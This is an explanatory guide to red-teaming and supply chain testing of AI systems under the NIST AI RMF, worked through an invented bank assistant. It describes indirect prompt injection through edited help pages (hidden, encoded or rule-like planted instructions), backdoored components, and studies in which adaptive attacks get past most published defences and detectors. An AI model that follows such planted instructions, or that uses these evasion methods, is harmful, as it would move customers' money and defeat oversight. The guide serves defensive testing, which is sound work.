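# Red-Teaming and Supply Chain Testing as Evidence in AI Risk Management

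## What red-teaming and supply chain testing are, and what the NIST framework asks of them

Red-teaming and supply chain testing are two ways of finding faults in an AI system before an attacker or customer finds them or they cause an accident. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try, in a structured way, to make the system fail. In supply chain testing, an organisation checks the origin and behaviour of the models, data, software and services it acquired from others, and whether anyone has altered them.

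Organisations run such tests to find things to repair, but they also cite the results to boards, customers and regulators as proof that a risk is under control, which is a stronger claim and needs more support. In the United States, a common reference point for that claim is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards.

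*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term "red team" to military and cybersecurity practice, where it meant an effort to uncover problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system". AI companies, regulators and organisers of public testing events now use the term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### The bank assistant

An invented system makes the differences easier to see. A bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, changes their addresses and issues refunds of up to $100. (The bank is fictional, and any figure attached to it is illustrative.) The bank put the assistant together from four parts:

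- a rented language model, which runs on the supplier's computers, so that the bank sends text and gets text back but never holds a copy of the model;
- a downloaded model for document search, which picks out the passages that bear on a customer's question;
- an open-source agent library, the software that turns the language model's output into actions such as changing an address;
- the bank's own documents, for example its refund rules.

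The bank wrote the documents. Everything else came from outside.

A red team might pose as a customer and try to get the assistant to change the address on someone else's account, or claim the same refund repeatedly with different stories. A supply chain tester would check whether the search model is the file its publisher released and whether the agent library contains a known vulnerability.

Red-teaming and supply chain testing catch different faults. Suppose someone planted a backdoor in the search model (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd string of characters). Red-teamers could talk to the assistant for weeks and never type the trigger. But every component could be genuine and unaltered, and the assistant could still give refunds to anyone who insisted long enough, because that fault lies in how the bank joined the components together.

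### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For example, the bank could ask its assistant a set list of questions about fees and count the right answers. A red-teamer works without a set list, so when the assistant refuses a refund, the red-teamer reads the refusal and tries another story. This finds faults that a list would miss, but it also makes results hard to compare because two red teams never run quite the same test. NIST (2025) treated the methods as separate parts of ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation that included model testing, red teaming and field testing, which looks at how people use a system.

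A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system through weaknesses in its software, network or configuration. Someone testing the bank this way might try to reach the server that runs the agent library. A red-teamer may need only the chat window and a plausible story to get a refund, without breaking into any computer. The distinction is not clear-cut, though. *AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists penetration testing separately, among the technical tests that the agency offers for deployed systems, but also reports that partners had begun asking CISA to run penetration tests on large language models.

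An audit compares an organisation's records and practices with stated criteria. An auditor could assess the bank assistant without prompting it, by checking records of who approved the search model, what the red team found and whether anyone fixed it. Test results are part of the evidence an audit uses.

Supply chain testing uses methods from all of these. The bank might run a benchmark on the search model to see whether it performs as its publisher reported, scan the agent library much as a penetration tester would, and read an audit report on the supplier of the rented model. Supply chain testing differs in that it focuses on parts somebody else made, and checks where they came from and whether anyone has altered them, as well as how they behave.

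Spring and Bawa go further and argue that all AI testing belongs inside ordinary software testing, because the problems supposedly peculiar to AI are old. Software had fatal safety faults at least as early as the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose timing errors led to several deaths in the 1980s, and conventional programs can also behave very differently after a small change in input. This seems right as advice on how to organise the work, since the bank does not need a second testing department for its assistant. However, faults in AI systems often take several trials to appear, a difference of degree that matters a good deal when interpreting results, because an attack that fails today may succeed tomorrow with the same words.

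### Who has to do the testing

US agencies have disagreed about whether a red team must come from outside. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. NIST adopted much the same definition, including the phrase "in collaboration with system developers", in its July 2024 Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF for systems that produce text, images and other content. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

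Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA in the same year, defined AI red-teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, similarly listed red-teaming and audits as independent external evaluations in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024).

Suppose the bank's security staff attack the assistant while its developers sit beside them and explain how it works. This is red-teaming as the executive order and NIST word it, but not as CISA does. So if the bank tells its board only that it "red-teamed the assistant", the board doesn't know who the attackers were, and their independence can affect how much the result proves. It is safer to use "red-teaming" for the method alone and to state separately who carried it out.

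Some researchers doubt that the term "red-teaming" is precise enough for rules. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues gathered publicly documented cases and surveyed the research literature. They asked whether red-teaming is a concrete practice that regulators can build requirements on, or a vague one "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". An assessor can avoid much of this problem by ignoring the label and asking what the testers did.

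### What the AI RMF contains on these tests

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that the other three depend on. Under Map, an organisation works out what a system is for, whom it affects, what it consists of and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, which can mean reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting them. NIST expects organisations to go back and forth between the functions for as long as the system is in use.

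The functions are divided into categories and then into 72 subcategories, most of which describe an outcome in a sentence or two. None mentions red-teaming by name. Five entries are most relevant to red-teaming and supply chain testing.

| Entry | What NIST wrote | For the bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | Regular assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or "independent assessors" | Someone outside the team that built the assistant takes part in assessing it |
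| Measure 2.7 | "security and resilience", as identified under Map, "are evaluated and documented" | The bank tests how the assistant holds up under attack and keeps a record |
| Govern 6 | Policies address "third-party software and data and other supply chain issues" | The bank has rules for approving outside components and a plan for their failure |
| Map 4 | The mapping of risks and benefits covers "all components of the AI system including third-party software and data" | The search model and the agent library are on the list, as well as the rented model |
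| Manage 3 | "AI risks and benefits from third-party entities are managed" | The bank keeps watching the components after launch |

The "and/or" in Measure 1.3 means an organisation can satisfy it without outsiders, as long as the people assessing the system did not build it. Measure 2.7 depends on Map, so if the bank never listed repeated refund claims as a risk, it can evaluate everything on its list and still miss them. NIST partly covers this gap in Measure 1.1, which has organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. An assessor should look for that document early, though it will contain only the omissions the bank knows about.

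NIST's explanation of third-party risk is more useful than the entries themselves. A supplier may measure risk differently from its customer and may not disclose its method. The customer can also create risks that the supplier had no reason to consider, through the way it uses a component. The company that rents out the language model may have red-teamed it thoroughly as a text generator, without testing what it could do once the bank connected it to customers' addresses and money.

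NIST mentions red-teaming by name in the Generative AI Profile. Under Measure 2.7, it suggests red-teaming to assess resilience against several groups of threats. People may abuse the system to attack others, for instance by having it write phishing messages. They may use prompt injection, slipping instructions into text that the system reads. Or they may attack the underlying model, for example by poisoning its training data or copying it through repeated queries. A neighbouring action covers backdoors and "compromised dependencies", meaning outside software that someone has tampered with.

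In the profile, NIST suggests that organisations test acquired components for "value chain risks", with examples ranging from data poisoning and malware to labour practices and geopolitical alignment. Technical tests cannot settle the last two. NIST also suggests reassessing a third-party model after fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use) or connecting it to a collection of documents. The bank has done this with its rented model, so by NIST's advice the supplier's earlier results are not enough.

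The profile also distinguishes red teams by their members:

- members of the general public, who bring their own experience and work best in large groups;
- experts in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity;
- a combination of experts and the public, where experts might check or rewrite the public's prompts;
- people working with generative AI, which can cost less than people alone and may bring out different harms.

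NIST says the quality of red-teaming results is related to the team's background and expertise, and that the results need further analysis before anyone uses them in decisions. It also warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting where people will use the system, and that attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions may not systematically assess whether it is valid or reliable.

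### No pass mark

NIST does not require anyone to follow the AI RMF, and organisations that do follow it may choose which parts to use. NIST writes that its actions "do not constitute a checklist". More importantly for anyone judging a test, the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", NIST's term for how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims.

The organisation therefore has to set its own pass mark. Under Map 1.5 it determines and documents its risk tolerance. Under Measure 2.6 it shows that the risk remaining in the system does not exceed that tolerance, and under Manage 1.1 it decides whether to go ahead. The bank might decide to stop the launch if a tester changes a stranger's address even once, but to accept an occasional mistaken refund. Another bank could set a different tolerance and still follow the same entries. Readers therefore learn very little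 from a statement that a system "aligns with the AI RMF" until they can compare the tolerance with the results.

NIST tells organisations to use the criteria in laws or sector rules where these already exist. For a bank, these include its supervisor's expectations. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has issued a framework for examiners with parts on testing and vendors.

### Where the framework stands

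Version 1.0 of the framework dates from January 2023. NIST calls it a living document and planned to review it formally by 2028. According to NIST's website, the White House sought changes sooner, using its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the five entries in the table concerns those subjects.

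In April 2026 NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure, which includes financial services. In its concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) promise support for rigorous testing and for visibility across the supply chain. One of their examples is a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets, software and services that make up a system.

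On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor to the whole framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's official term for AI since autumn 2026. Newer guidance, such as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also uses the term throughout.

### Evidence value

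An organisation can follow every relevant entry in the NIST framework and still learn little from its tests. A result's evidence value is how much it should change someone's belief about whether a risk is under control. This depends on how often the test would give the same result if the risk were *not* under control.

If a test passes 95% of sound systems and 30% of faulty ones (the figures are illustrative), then in a group of 80 sound and 20 faulty systems, 76 sound and 6 faulty ones pass. The odds that a given system is sound are 4 to 1 before the test. Among the systems that pass, they are 76 to 6, or about 12.7 to 1. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of soundness by about 3.2, which is 95% divided by 30%. This multiplier would be the same for any other mix of sound and faulty systems, but the final odds would differ.

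Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio. In risk work, a convenient form is the probability of the result if the risk is uncontrolled, divided by its probability if the risk is controlled. For a pass the ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32, so a pass divides the odds of a fault by about 3.2. For a failure the ratio is 0.70 / 0.05, or 14, so a failure multiplies those odds by 14 and is much stronger evidence than a pass. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and so provides no evidence.

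A system that passes still has about a 7% chance of being faulty, down from 20% before the test, because 6 of the 82 systems that passed are faulty. Whether 7% is acceptable depends on the harm a fault could do and on the risk tolerance the organisation has set.

The figure to ask about is the 30%, the share of faulty systems that pass the test. If that share had been 90%, a pass would have multiplied the odds that the system was sound by only 1.06, yet the report to the board might have looked the same. To estimate the share, somebody has to run the test on systems with known faults. The closest provision in the AI RMF is Measure 2.13, under which organisations evaluate how effective their own testing is.

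## Scoping a red-team test

A red team can try only a small part of what attackers might try, so someone has to choose which part. It helps to settle the following in order, because each decision narrows the next: the claim to be tested, the threat model, the system and version, the testers' access, the team, the amount of effort, the criterion of success and the rule for stopping. The organisation should write down all of these decisions before testing starts, because anyone who makes them later will already know which choices would make the result look better.

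### The claim

A good claim to test is one that a single observation could prove wrong. "Hidden instructions in a document cannot trigger an unauthorised refund" is such a claim, because one such refund would refute it. "The assistant is safe" is too vague, because people could argue indefinitely about whether a given reply was unsafe. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) advises people planning a system to state what they cannot allow it to do, as well as what they want from it. The paper argues that this often reveals assumptions nobody had noticed.

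Broad claims are closer to what a board worries about, but narrow ones are easier to test, so the usual approach is to split a broad worry into narrow claims. If a bank fears losing money through its AI assistant, it can run separate tests for hidden instructions, repeated refund claims and refunds to the wrong account. Even then, a red team can only look for counterexamples, and no number of failed attempts can prove that the assistant cannot fail in one of these ways.

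### The threat model

A threat model states who might cause harm, with what access, skill and resources, and to what end. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US non-profit, advised NIST to treat threat modelling as essential for deciding what to red-team first (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*). With catastrophic misuse of the most capable models in mind, it also recommended simulating well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries. A $100 refund attracts less determined adversaries, although a gang that automated a thousand such refunds would collect $100,000.

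The bank starts with two kinds of attacker. One is a customer who wants a share tip and can use only the chat window. The other is a contractor who has no access to the refund tool but can edit the help pages that the assistant reads. Putting instructions for the assistant in those pages is called indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) explains that generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls the data can give the model instructions.

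The threat model contains only what its writers thought of. To look for gaps, they can compare it with an attack taxonomy, a classified list of known attacks. NIST published a draft of its newest taxonomy on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al., 2026), which has the same title as the March 2025 edition, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions through tools, and has a new index of attacks on them. The draft therefore suits the bank assistant better than the 2025 edition, which gave agents only a short section. The draft may change, so the bank should record which edition it used.

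The check itself is simple. For every entry in the taxonomy, the bank asks whether its threat model includes such an attacker. If not, it adds one, passes the matter to another test, or writes down why it is leaving the attacker out. With three of the attacker capabilities from the 2025 edition, the check looks like this:

| Capability | Who could have it at the bank | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
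| Query access: sending messages to the model | Any customer | Already in the threat model |
| Resource control: changing documents or web pages that the model reads while running | The contractor who edits help pages | Already in the threat model |
| Model control: changing the model's parameters | The language model's supplier, or whoever published or tampered with the search model | Missing; the bank passes it to supply chain testing |

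The threat model also leaves out some goals an attacker might have. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on availability (whether the system works at all), integrity (whether it does what it should) and privacy, as well as misuse. The bank's two attackers want money and advice, but a planted instruction could also expose customers' addresses or stop the assistant working. The bank schedules a separate privacy test and leaves out availability because its telephone line can take over if the assistant fails.

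The index of the 2025 edition omits one attack that is numbered in the text, an injected order to carry out a time-consuming task before answering, so anyone who checked against the index alone would miss it. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out failures that involve no adversary. The bank therefore has to think of such cases itself, such as an honest customer who keeps asking "but which fund would *you* choose?" and finally gets an answer.

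### The system and its version

A language model on its own and the product built around it need different tests. NIST, NSA and CISA say an agent system typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The bank's scaffolding is the agent library. The product also has input and output filters around the library, and permission checks on refunds.

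Testing the model on its own shows how easily an attacker can get it to follow planted instructions. The result is useful for comparing suppliers, and a supplier's other customers can use it too. Testing the product shows whether a planted instruction can move money at this bank. The two results can differ in either direction. The model may follow the instruction and request a refund, but the permission check rejects the request. Or the model may resist every attack typed into a chat window, then follow the same words when the search model delivers them in what looks like the bank's own refund rules.

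To support the refund claim, the bank has to test the product with the refund tool connected. Testing the model alone is still useful because it shows how much depends on the permission check. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. A bank that takes this advice relies mainly on the permission check and treats the model's good behaviour as extra protection.

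Whether testers leave the safeguards on depends on what they want to measure. They may switch them off to measure a model's capability, meaning what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The safeguards have to stay on if the test is meant to show whether they work. Vassilev and colleagues show capability and safeguard evaluations as separate steps in their map of a model's development.

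Confusing a capability test with a test of controls leads to errors in both directions. Reading a capability result as a test of controls makes customers look more dangerous than they are, and a clean result with the filters on is weak evidence of what the model could do without them. The bank can run both tests on a test copy. It first turns the permission check off and counts how often the model requests an improper refund, then turns the check on and counts how many of those refunds go through. It would need the supplier's help to switch off refusals that the supplier trained into the rented model.

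Tests with safeguards off also need containment. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reported that the incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA emphasizes unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. At the bank, containment means invented accounts and no connection to real payments.

The scope should also name the exact version of each component, the filter settings and the date of the document collection. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures vulnerabilities at one moment, and that new attacks or more capable models can change the result. The supplier of a rented model may also update it. If the supplier offers a fixed version, the bank should test and deploy that one. Otherwise, the bank can record the test dates and repeat some attempts at the end to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

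### Access, team and effort

Security testers distinguish between white-box testing, with full knowledge of the system, black-box testing, with almost none, and gray-box testing, which falls in between. Black-box testing puts testers in a customer's position. White-box testing usually finds more in the same time, which matters when testers have a week and real attackers have no deadline. Attackers may not need inside knowledge, however. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that people can develop on openly available models and then use against closed ones.

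It helps to separate what testers know from how they may attack. The bank can show them the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and the logs, but let them attack only through the chat window or the documents. Any failure they find is then one a real attacker could cause, and they waste less time guessing. A later section covers the harder question of how much access outside testers should get.

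Choosing the team involves a similar trade-off, since people who know the system well may search too narrowly. The best evidence on this comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which is based on semi-structured interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. The researchers recruited participants through professional and social networks, then through the participants' contacts. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions and the other 15, which averaged 46 minutes, as the formal study. They coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience of red-teaming. An interview study like this can show that something happens and how, but not how often.

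One participant told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for faults in the training and became less creative. Outside experts also have blind spots. Psychologists who advised on a therapy system did not foresee that users would be confused or annoyed when an AI sent them standard questionnaires. One company mixed particularly aggressive users with its professional testers. Majumdar and colleagues want teams drawn from several fields, with policy experts looking for conflicts with regulation and specialists judging real-world effects. Rank also matters. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side.

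The bank can limit the testers' effort by number of attempts, hours or budget. A fixed number of attempts makes results easier to compare, while a time limit leaves testers free to follow a promising lead. Whichever the bank chooses, it has to define an attempt. Some attacks begin with harmless messages and build up gradually, so a test that counts each message as an attempt and then resets the chat will miss them. Limits on how fast the supplier accepts messages can also hold testers back, and Ee and colleagues suggest lifting these limits for outside red teams.

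Excluding known attacks also wastes effort. A manager in the interview study told testers to use their imaginations, because the engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. That may be true, but testers could check it with a few attempts. Even a test with a generous budget can miss attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck would find.

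### Success and stopping

The success criterion defines what counts as a successful attack. The bank can check its ledger to see whether a refund went through, whatever the assistant wrote. It has only the conversation to go on when testing for investment advice, so it needs a written definition and a grader to apply it.

A list of forbidden words can't reliably show whether the assistant recommended a fund, because it could recommend one without using any listed word, or use several of them while declining to recommend one. Word lists are still quick to use, and two people using the same list will agree on the result. One expert in the interview study, invited to red-team a government chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them.

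Testers can stop at the first failure, after a set number of attempts, or when time runs out. One failure refutes a claim that something cannot happen, so stopping there saves money. Continuing shows how often the attack works and may uncover other faults to repair. Testers should choose a stopping rule before they start, because otherwise someone can end the test at a convenient moment. A participant in the interview study said that on the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In another test, testers got into the back end of a weather prediction system, and managers who had at first liked the results ordered them to halt. A written rule might not have prevented either intervention, but it would have made the departure from the plan visible.

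### What a technical scope leaves out

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has shrunk from an exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in models. They would keep model testing but add red-teaming of the whole system from the first idea to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, makes a similar argument. It finds that most generative AI red-teaming consists of gathering critical thinkers, giving them access to a system, inviting them to provoke bad behaviour and analysing the results. It argues that red teams should also examine the organisation that builds the model and the society that will use it.

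The interview study supports part of this. Eleven participants said red-teaming came after the software was built, and four said it came just before release, when a finding about the basic design means expensive rework. When asked whom they were protecting, participants gave vague and inconsistent answers, such as people who believe others easily and "only consumers" of one shopping platform. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety to avoid regulators' attention, a goal that testers could not have discovered by prompting a model.

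The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose its assistant blocks every improper refund but also refuses refunds it owes to customers with poor English, and the bank has closed the branches where these customers used to complain. The assistant would still get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether it blocks improper refunds.

A narrow scope gives a result that other people can check. Another team can repeat 300 attempts against a named version and see whether money moves. They can't test the claim that "the assistant has no harmful effects on society" this way, because nobody has said what would count against it. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on defences are routinely incomparable because researchers use different assumptions and methods, and wider, vaguer scopes would make this worse.

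The reply is right about how to run a test, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what organisations choose to test. The bank should raise the broad questions earlier, when it picks its claims, and in a list of what the test leaves out. It also needs a study of complaints and refusals to cover the customers who don't get their refunds, and the board should see that study next to the red-team result.

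### The bank assistant's two claims

The bank's full scope might look like this. All its details are illustrative.

| Decision | Claim 1: refunds | Claim 2: investment advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden instructions in a document cannot trigger an unauthorised refund | Customers cannot obtain prohibited investment advice |
| Threat model | A contractor who edits help pages, and a customer who asks the question that brings up the altered page; they want money | A customer with an ordinary account and no technical skill, who may mean no harm |
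| System | Release 3.1, complete, with refund tool, filters and permission checks on; a copy of the live system with invented accounts | The same release and copy, with everything on |
| Access | Testers see the system prompt and logs, but attack only through documents and ordinary customer questions | Testers see the system prompt and the bank's advice rules, but attack only through the chat window |
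| Team | Two security testers who did not build the assistant, and a refunds clerk | The same two testers, a compliance officer and a branch employee |
| Effort | 300 attempts: 30 scenarios with 10 variants each; an attempt is one conversation of up to 5 customer messages | 300 attempts: 30 scenarios with 10 variants each; an attempt is one conversation of up to 20 customer messages |
| Attacker succeeds if | The copy's ledger shows a refund that the bank's refund rules do not allow | The assistant recommends buying, selling or holding a particular investment, or says that one suits the customer |
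| Stopping rule | Testers complete all 300 attempts, even after a failure, unless the test touches real accounts or the supplier changes the model | The same |

"Release 3.1" stands for a full list of component versions, settings and documents, which the bank attaches to the plan.

For the first claim, the testers create the 30 scenarios by combining six ordinary customer questions, such as one about overdraft fees, with five ways of planting the instruction. They can write it openly, put it in a part of the page readers don't see, encode it, place it in a second document that the first one directs the assistant to, or word it like one of the bank's own refund rules. For the second claim, they combine ten situations, such as an inheritance or an approaching retirement, with three approaches: honest persistence, role-play, and a conversation that moves gradually from general facts to a recommendation.

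The testers fix the first variant of each scenario in advance and write the other nine after reading the assistant's earlier replies. If they fixed all ten in advance, the test would be a benchmark. They use different scenarios to explore different routes, and variants to catch faults that depend on wording or appear only some of the time. But the bank learns less from ten variants of one idea than from ten separate ideas, so it shouldn't treat 300 attempts as 300 independent trials. Before the counted attempts begin, the team also tries its procedure on a positive control, a copy of the assistant with a known fault.

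If an attack succeeds, the bank repairs the fault and tests the new release with fresh attempts. It doesn't use the new results to replace any in the old total.

### A bad scope on paper

A bad scope can look quite respectable. The bank's security team might have written this instead:

> We red-teamed the AI assistant over several days, using prompt injection and other attacks. For safety, we disabled refunds and address changes. We found no significant issues.

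The note doesn't specify a version, so after the next update nobody can tell whether the result still applies. The missing tools are a bigger problem because an assistant with no refund tool cannot issue a refund, so the test would have come out clean whether or not the fault existed. The clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the refund claim. The team was right to protect real money, but it could have done so by testing a copy with the refund tool and invented accounts.

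The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. Suppose the assistant told a tester that a certain bond fund "would suit someone in your position". Without a definition, and with the launch a week away, the bank could decide that this was general information, but the definition in the full plan makes it a failure.

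## Running a red-team test

The bank's plan allows 300 counted attempts for each of its two claims. Before using any of them, the testers should check that the test works by running a few scenarios from start to finish without counting the results. Most of the problems they find will be mundane, such as a planted page that the search model never retrieves or a chat that keeps its memory between attempts. But these problems matter because an attack that never reached the assistant would be counted as one that the assistant resisted.

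Widely used test suites have such faults too. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, describes several days of work on AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces for testing attacks on AI agents. That work included fixing bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios.

### The positive control

A trial run doesn't show whether the testers can make the assistant fail, or whether they would notice if it did. For that they need the positive control, which the bank makes by copying release 3.1 and switching off the refund permission check, so that any refund the model requests goes through. The testers then run their 30 refund scenarios on this copy, with the same limit of ten variants each and the same check of the ledger that they will use later. They succeed in 27 of the 30 scenarios, meaning that at least one variant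 produced a refund that the bank's rules do not allow. (The figure is illustrative.)

The bank now knows that its attacks can get past the model and that its ledger check detects the refund when they do. If the testers had succeeded in only three scenarios, a clean result on the real release would have been much weaker evidence.

The testers should check the other three scenarios before the main test and fix any in which the altered page never reached the model. A scenario can stay as it is if the model received the instruction but did not follow it.

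A weakness of this control is that its fault is so large. A real fault in release 3.1 would probably be smaller, such as a permission check that compares the amount with the $100 limit but doesn't check that the account belongs to the customer. Testers who can get money out of a copy with no check might still miss that. The bank could make a harder control by leaving the check on and having a developer plant one small defect in it, without telling the testers what it is. For the advice claim, it could delete the advice rules from the system prompt and see whether the testers and the grader detect the difference.

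### The main attempts

Under the plan, testers write nine of every ten variants after reading the assistant's earlier replies. This takes more work than running a stock list of attacks, but there is good evidence that the extra work is worthwhile.

CAISI tested agents that used an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, placed in data that the agents came across during ordinary tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one AgentDojo setting, a simulated workplace. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back, so it didn't work only on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings,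 one of which simulates banking.

The model is now old, so neither percentage describes a current system, but later work on defences found a similar gap. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and adapted an attack method for each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

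Four of the defences were detectors, separate programs that screen a model's input or output much as the bank's filters do. An automated search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The bank's filters may still be useful, because the search used each detector's confidence score, which a customer at a chat window cannot see, and Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken with any amount of effort. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. But a bank that tests its filters only with published attacks will learn little about how well they work against an attacker who adapts.

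Testers also need to repeat attacks, because one that fails at first may work later. CAISI tested attacks on five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious program, and found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. The bank's testers can replace some of their ten variants with exact repeats of an attack that almost worked.

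### Grading and confirming

The bank grades refunds from its transaction ledger because the assistant could make a refund without mentioning it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition about attacks that are also concealed from the user. An attack generally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

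That competition used two kinds of grader. A program compared the agent's actions with the target action, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria, with 7 as the threshold. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both graders, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The organisers took the threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

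The bank also needs both kinds, one for each claim. A short script can compare every refund in the copy's ledger with the refund rules, and the refunds clerk can settle any case where the rules are unclear. For the advice claim, a language model reads each conversation alongside the written definition, decides whether the assistant broke it, and quotes the sentence it based that decision on.

Model graders make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable enough that they checked all their successful attacks by hand. This catches false alarms, but it can't catch successes that the grader missed. The compliance officer on the bank's team should therefore read every conversation that the grader marks as a successful attack *and* a random sample of the rest. In competitions, missed successes are easier to find because participants who want the prize money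 will complain. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which automated graders ruled first and human experts reviewed appeals. But participants have no such reason to appeal when the grader awards them a success by mistake.

Someone other than the finder should then confirm each failure. This person starts from a fresh copy of the same release, enters the same words several times and looks for innocent explanations, such as the test account really being owed a refund. Because the model's behaviour varies, the finding still stands if the attack doesn't work again, as long as the ledger shows the money moving. The confirmer should also trace the cause, because the developers need to know whether the search model, the language model or the permission check let the attack through.

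### Repair and retest

Suppose the assistant tells a tester that a certain bond fund "would suit someone in your position". The quickest fix is to have the output filter block that phrase. The same conversation will then pass a retest, but the assistant may still say that the fund "fits your situation nicely".

Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had a subtler version of this problem. Their inventors had trained models on collections of attacks, hoping they would learn to resist others, but new attacks still got through. The bank should therefore repeat the old attacks to see whether the repair works, but use new ones to judge whether the fault is gone. The developers shouldn't see the new attacks until they have finished the repair.

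The testers should also run the new scenarios on the positive control, since the result of 27 out of 30 applies only to the old set. They should then put some ordinary requests to the repaired assistant, because a filter that blocks every mention of a fund would stop the prohibited advice but also prevent customers from asking about a fund's fees.

How much retesting a repair needs also depends on where it is made. If the developers correct a permission check, they can read the code and test it on every kind of refund. A new sentence in the system prompt only makes the model less likely to misbehave, so it needs a longer retest.

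### Who does the attacking

The bank plans to use a small team of experts, who can follow a lead through several steps and can often explain why an attack worked. The refunds clerk may know of an exception in the rules that no outsider would think of. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human attackers the details of any defences, which is easy with a team in the same building.

A red-team test mainly takes skilled people's time, and its main weakness is that a small team can think of only a limited number of things to try. The team members may also have similar lives. In Ren and colleagues' interview study, participants were between 20 and 35 years old and only two were women. The interviewers found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. A team like that might never try the questions that a recently widowed customer who has not managed money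 before would ask.

#### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more people. Zou and colleagues ran one in March and April 2025 that drew almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times and succeeded against every model. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The bank therefore has reason to consider the contractor who edits help pages at least as serious a threat as the customer.

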